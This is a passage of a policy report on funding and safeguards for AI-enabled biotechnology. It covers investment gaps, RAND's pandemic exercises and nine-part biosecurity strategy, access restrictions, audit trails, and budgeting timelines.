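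Some of the other awards fund trials before a larger commitment. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) explains that teams with first-phase awards must develop a way of working with AI and rigorously test whether it speeds up discovery or improves predictions, and that the results are meant to guide later investment. By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). As in the investment example, first-phase trials are worth funding only if a bad result can stop further funding.

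Congress also used the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, to restrict federal purchases from biotechnology companies linked to foreign adversaries. Defence policy acts set policy and authorise programmes, but separate appropriations acts fund them. A programme can therefore exist in law for a year or more without funding.

### Public money and private returns

Governments don't have to pay for every useful laboratory, because private investors will fund some of them. Chenny Zhang, a specialist in biotechnology venture capital, told the National Academies workshop in 2024 that private investors look for financial value and public investors look for strategic value. Technologies high in both attract the most money. Zhang saw the best opportunity for public money in companies with high strategic value whose financial value falls slightly short of what private investors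 need. These companies were also the most likely to become missed opportunities that let other countries get ahead.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each need $100 million to build an automated laboratory, and each laboratory would be worth $40 million to national security. Investors expect returns worth $95 million from the first and $30 million from the second, so they refuse both. The government could secure the first laboratory with $5 million. The second would need $70 million, which is more than the $40 million it would be worth to national security.

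James Wang of the investment firm Creative Ventures was more wary. Wang thought that government support for basic research had worked well when private companies turned the results into products, and many of the companies the firm invests in grew out of such research. But Wang warned governments against artificially picking winners and continuing to fund technologies and companies with no inherent value, which keeps a market going without producing innovation or growth.

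The two arguments conflict more in practice than in principle. To apply Chenny Zhang's rule, officials must know whether a company is $5 million short, $70 million short, or not short at all. The company usually knows this better than they do, and it has a strong incentive to present itself as only slightly short. Officials also have to put a figure on strategic value. Rob Carlson of Planetary Technologies told the workshop that the United States had not clearly defined the "national interest" in biotechnology, so almost any company can claim to serve it.

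Some kinds of support depend less on choosing the right company. Chenny Zhang suggested shortening the time to market, or helping the market grow, so that private investors find more projects worthwhile. A government could promise to buy a set quantity of a medicine from whoever meets the specification first, and it could also pay for shared facilities. Zhang noted that platform technologies, which support many products, sometimes attract less private money because they don't immediately produce anything to sell to consumers.

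A shortage of data holds back biological AI, so sharing data could speed up the field. According to James Wang, however, a start-up's advantage lies mainly in data that others lack, so a public dataset could make some companies less attractive to investors. Carlson and Chenny Zhang added that other countries can benefit from open data that American taxpayers paid for. A government therefore has to decide whether it cares more about the speed of the whole field or its lead over rivals.

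### What officials wanted in a simulated pandemic

Protection against misuse needs investment too, and disagreement about probabilities is greatest here. One response is to ask what officials would need if the worst happened. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

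In this series of exercises, participants play members of a US National Security Council committee and recommend a response to the President, according to RAND's report on another scenario. Each session lasts two hours. Girven, one of the researchers, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work, and a way to monitor the spread of dangerous AI-enabled capabilities. Planners can't yet calculate a capability gap from this list, because it doesn't specify how early the warning must come or how early it comes now. The choice of scenario also affects the ranking, since people who have just spent two hours in a simulated pandemic will naturally want earlier warning of one.

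The disagreements may be as useful to planners as the priorities. Shenk and colleagues found that participants' recommendations consistently depended on a few judgements, including whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Planners could treat these judgements as assumptions, look for evidence on each and attach signposts to them.

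Early warning is a robust choice because it helps whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* makes a related case for defences against pandemics of known viruses. Its author, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks that near-term risks from AI are similar to those from natural pandemics and older kinds of weapons programme, so the same defences should be central. Those defences would still be worth building if the author has underestimated AI.

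### RAND's nine safeguards

RAND published a broader strategy in August 2026. It concentrates on extreme events, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, as its lead author, Steph Guerra, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The nine measures in RAND (2026) fall into four groups:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open-source models and controlled access to sensitive systems.
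- One extends the screening of customers and products to more of the materials that a weapon would require.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three deter attacks through early warning, the ability to identify who was responsible, and a rapid response to outbreaks.

The mixture reflects the range of possible attackers. Screening may stop a lone individual with few resources, but a state can make its own materials and train its own staff. A state is more likely to hold back if it expects to be caught, or if a quick response would leave an attack with little effect. In this strategy, a vaccine programme therefore has some deterrent value even in years when nobody needs the vaccine.

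Several imperfect safeguards can together provide strong protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each stop half of all attempts. One attempt in eight gets past all three if their failures are independent, but as many as half could if the same false identity defeats all of them. Sharing information can help, because enquiries that look harmless to each company may form a worrying pattern when seen together. This requires a shared system that no single company or agency can build.

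RAND designed the strategy to work across many possible futures, without requiring agreement on how fast AI will improve. Some of the measures will take years to build. The report's main findings, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, include a warning that delaying until the threats are undeniable "will be waiting too long". Delay has the same effect here as it did for the pilot in the investment example. This is a good argument for starting the slow and widely useful measures now, but a weaker one for measures that impose large costs if the threat turns out to be small.

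Access restrictions have the clearest drawbacks. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Guerra said that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, and that openly available biological tools and data were a bigger concern than those companies already keep private. The same open data help researchers find medicines. Guerra proposes tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. How much this would hinder science would depend on how long approval takes and whether researchers at small or foreign institutions can get it. Several measures would also lose much of their effect if the United States acted alone, since a determined user could turn to a supplier or model elsewhere.

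RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND and Helena, a partner organisation, have tried to turn ideas like these into working plans. At a workshop in January 2026, 22 participants proposed safeguards and identified how each might fail. In May, 15 policy specialists worked out what each safeguard would need, including resources, responsible organisations and measures of success.

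### Why good forecasts go unused

A correct forecast may still not lead to action. Suppose analysts had predicted in 2024 that an AI would soon run thousands of laboratory operations in a row. A defence official could have believed them and still been unable to act, because purchasing staff compare offers with written requirements, and none stated that the armed forces needed such a capability. The Pentagon's 2025 requirements reform may help if a biological problem ranks high on its new annual list.

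The Federation of American Scientists (2026) also reports experts' concern that tests of leading AI models lag behind what the models can do, which makes it hard to set credible baselines or track change. Officials who don't know what current systems can do will struggle to write requirements for future ones. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) recommends preparing datasets, test beds and experts before a crisis, along with repeatable trials of how much AI helps people.

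Often no office is ready to take the technology on. A research agency may pay for a prototype, but another organisation has to buy and maintain the technology and train people to use it. The National Academies committee pointed out that potential users may also hesitate because they consider biotechnology infeasible, risky or worse than what they have. A forecast of rapid progress may not persuade them, particularly if earlier forecasts were exaggerated.

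Safeguards have the same problem. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose tamper-evident records of how people use AI to design biological sequences. The technical parts already exist and work in other fields, but the shared system lacks an organisation to run it and enough staff to read the records and act on them. Berke and colleagues therefore recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology.

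Budgeting is also slower than AI progress. EIN Presswire's *HHS joins AI initiative on scientific research; OSTP releases AI report* describes a White House memo of 22 July 2026 that sets research priorities for fiscal 2028, which begins more than 14 months later, on 1 October 2027. If METR's time horizons for software tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 16-fold in that time. Laboratory work will probably improve more slowly, but an agency that named a particular AI model in its budget request would be buying one that was long out of date.

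Agencies can partly avoid this by requesting money for a task, such as "produce a countermeasure within 14 days", instead of a product, and choosing the equipment later. They can also hold some money in reserve and agree in advance which signpost will trigger its release. Legislators may reasonably resist, because flexible money is harder to supervise and an agency could spend it on a favourite project. Tying the reserve to a published signpost gives them something to check. Agencies must fund buildings, trained staff and reliable supplies of ingredients before the signpost is reached, but these go out of date much more slowly than the software.
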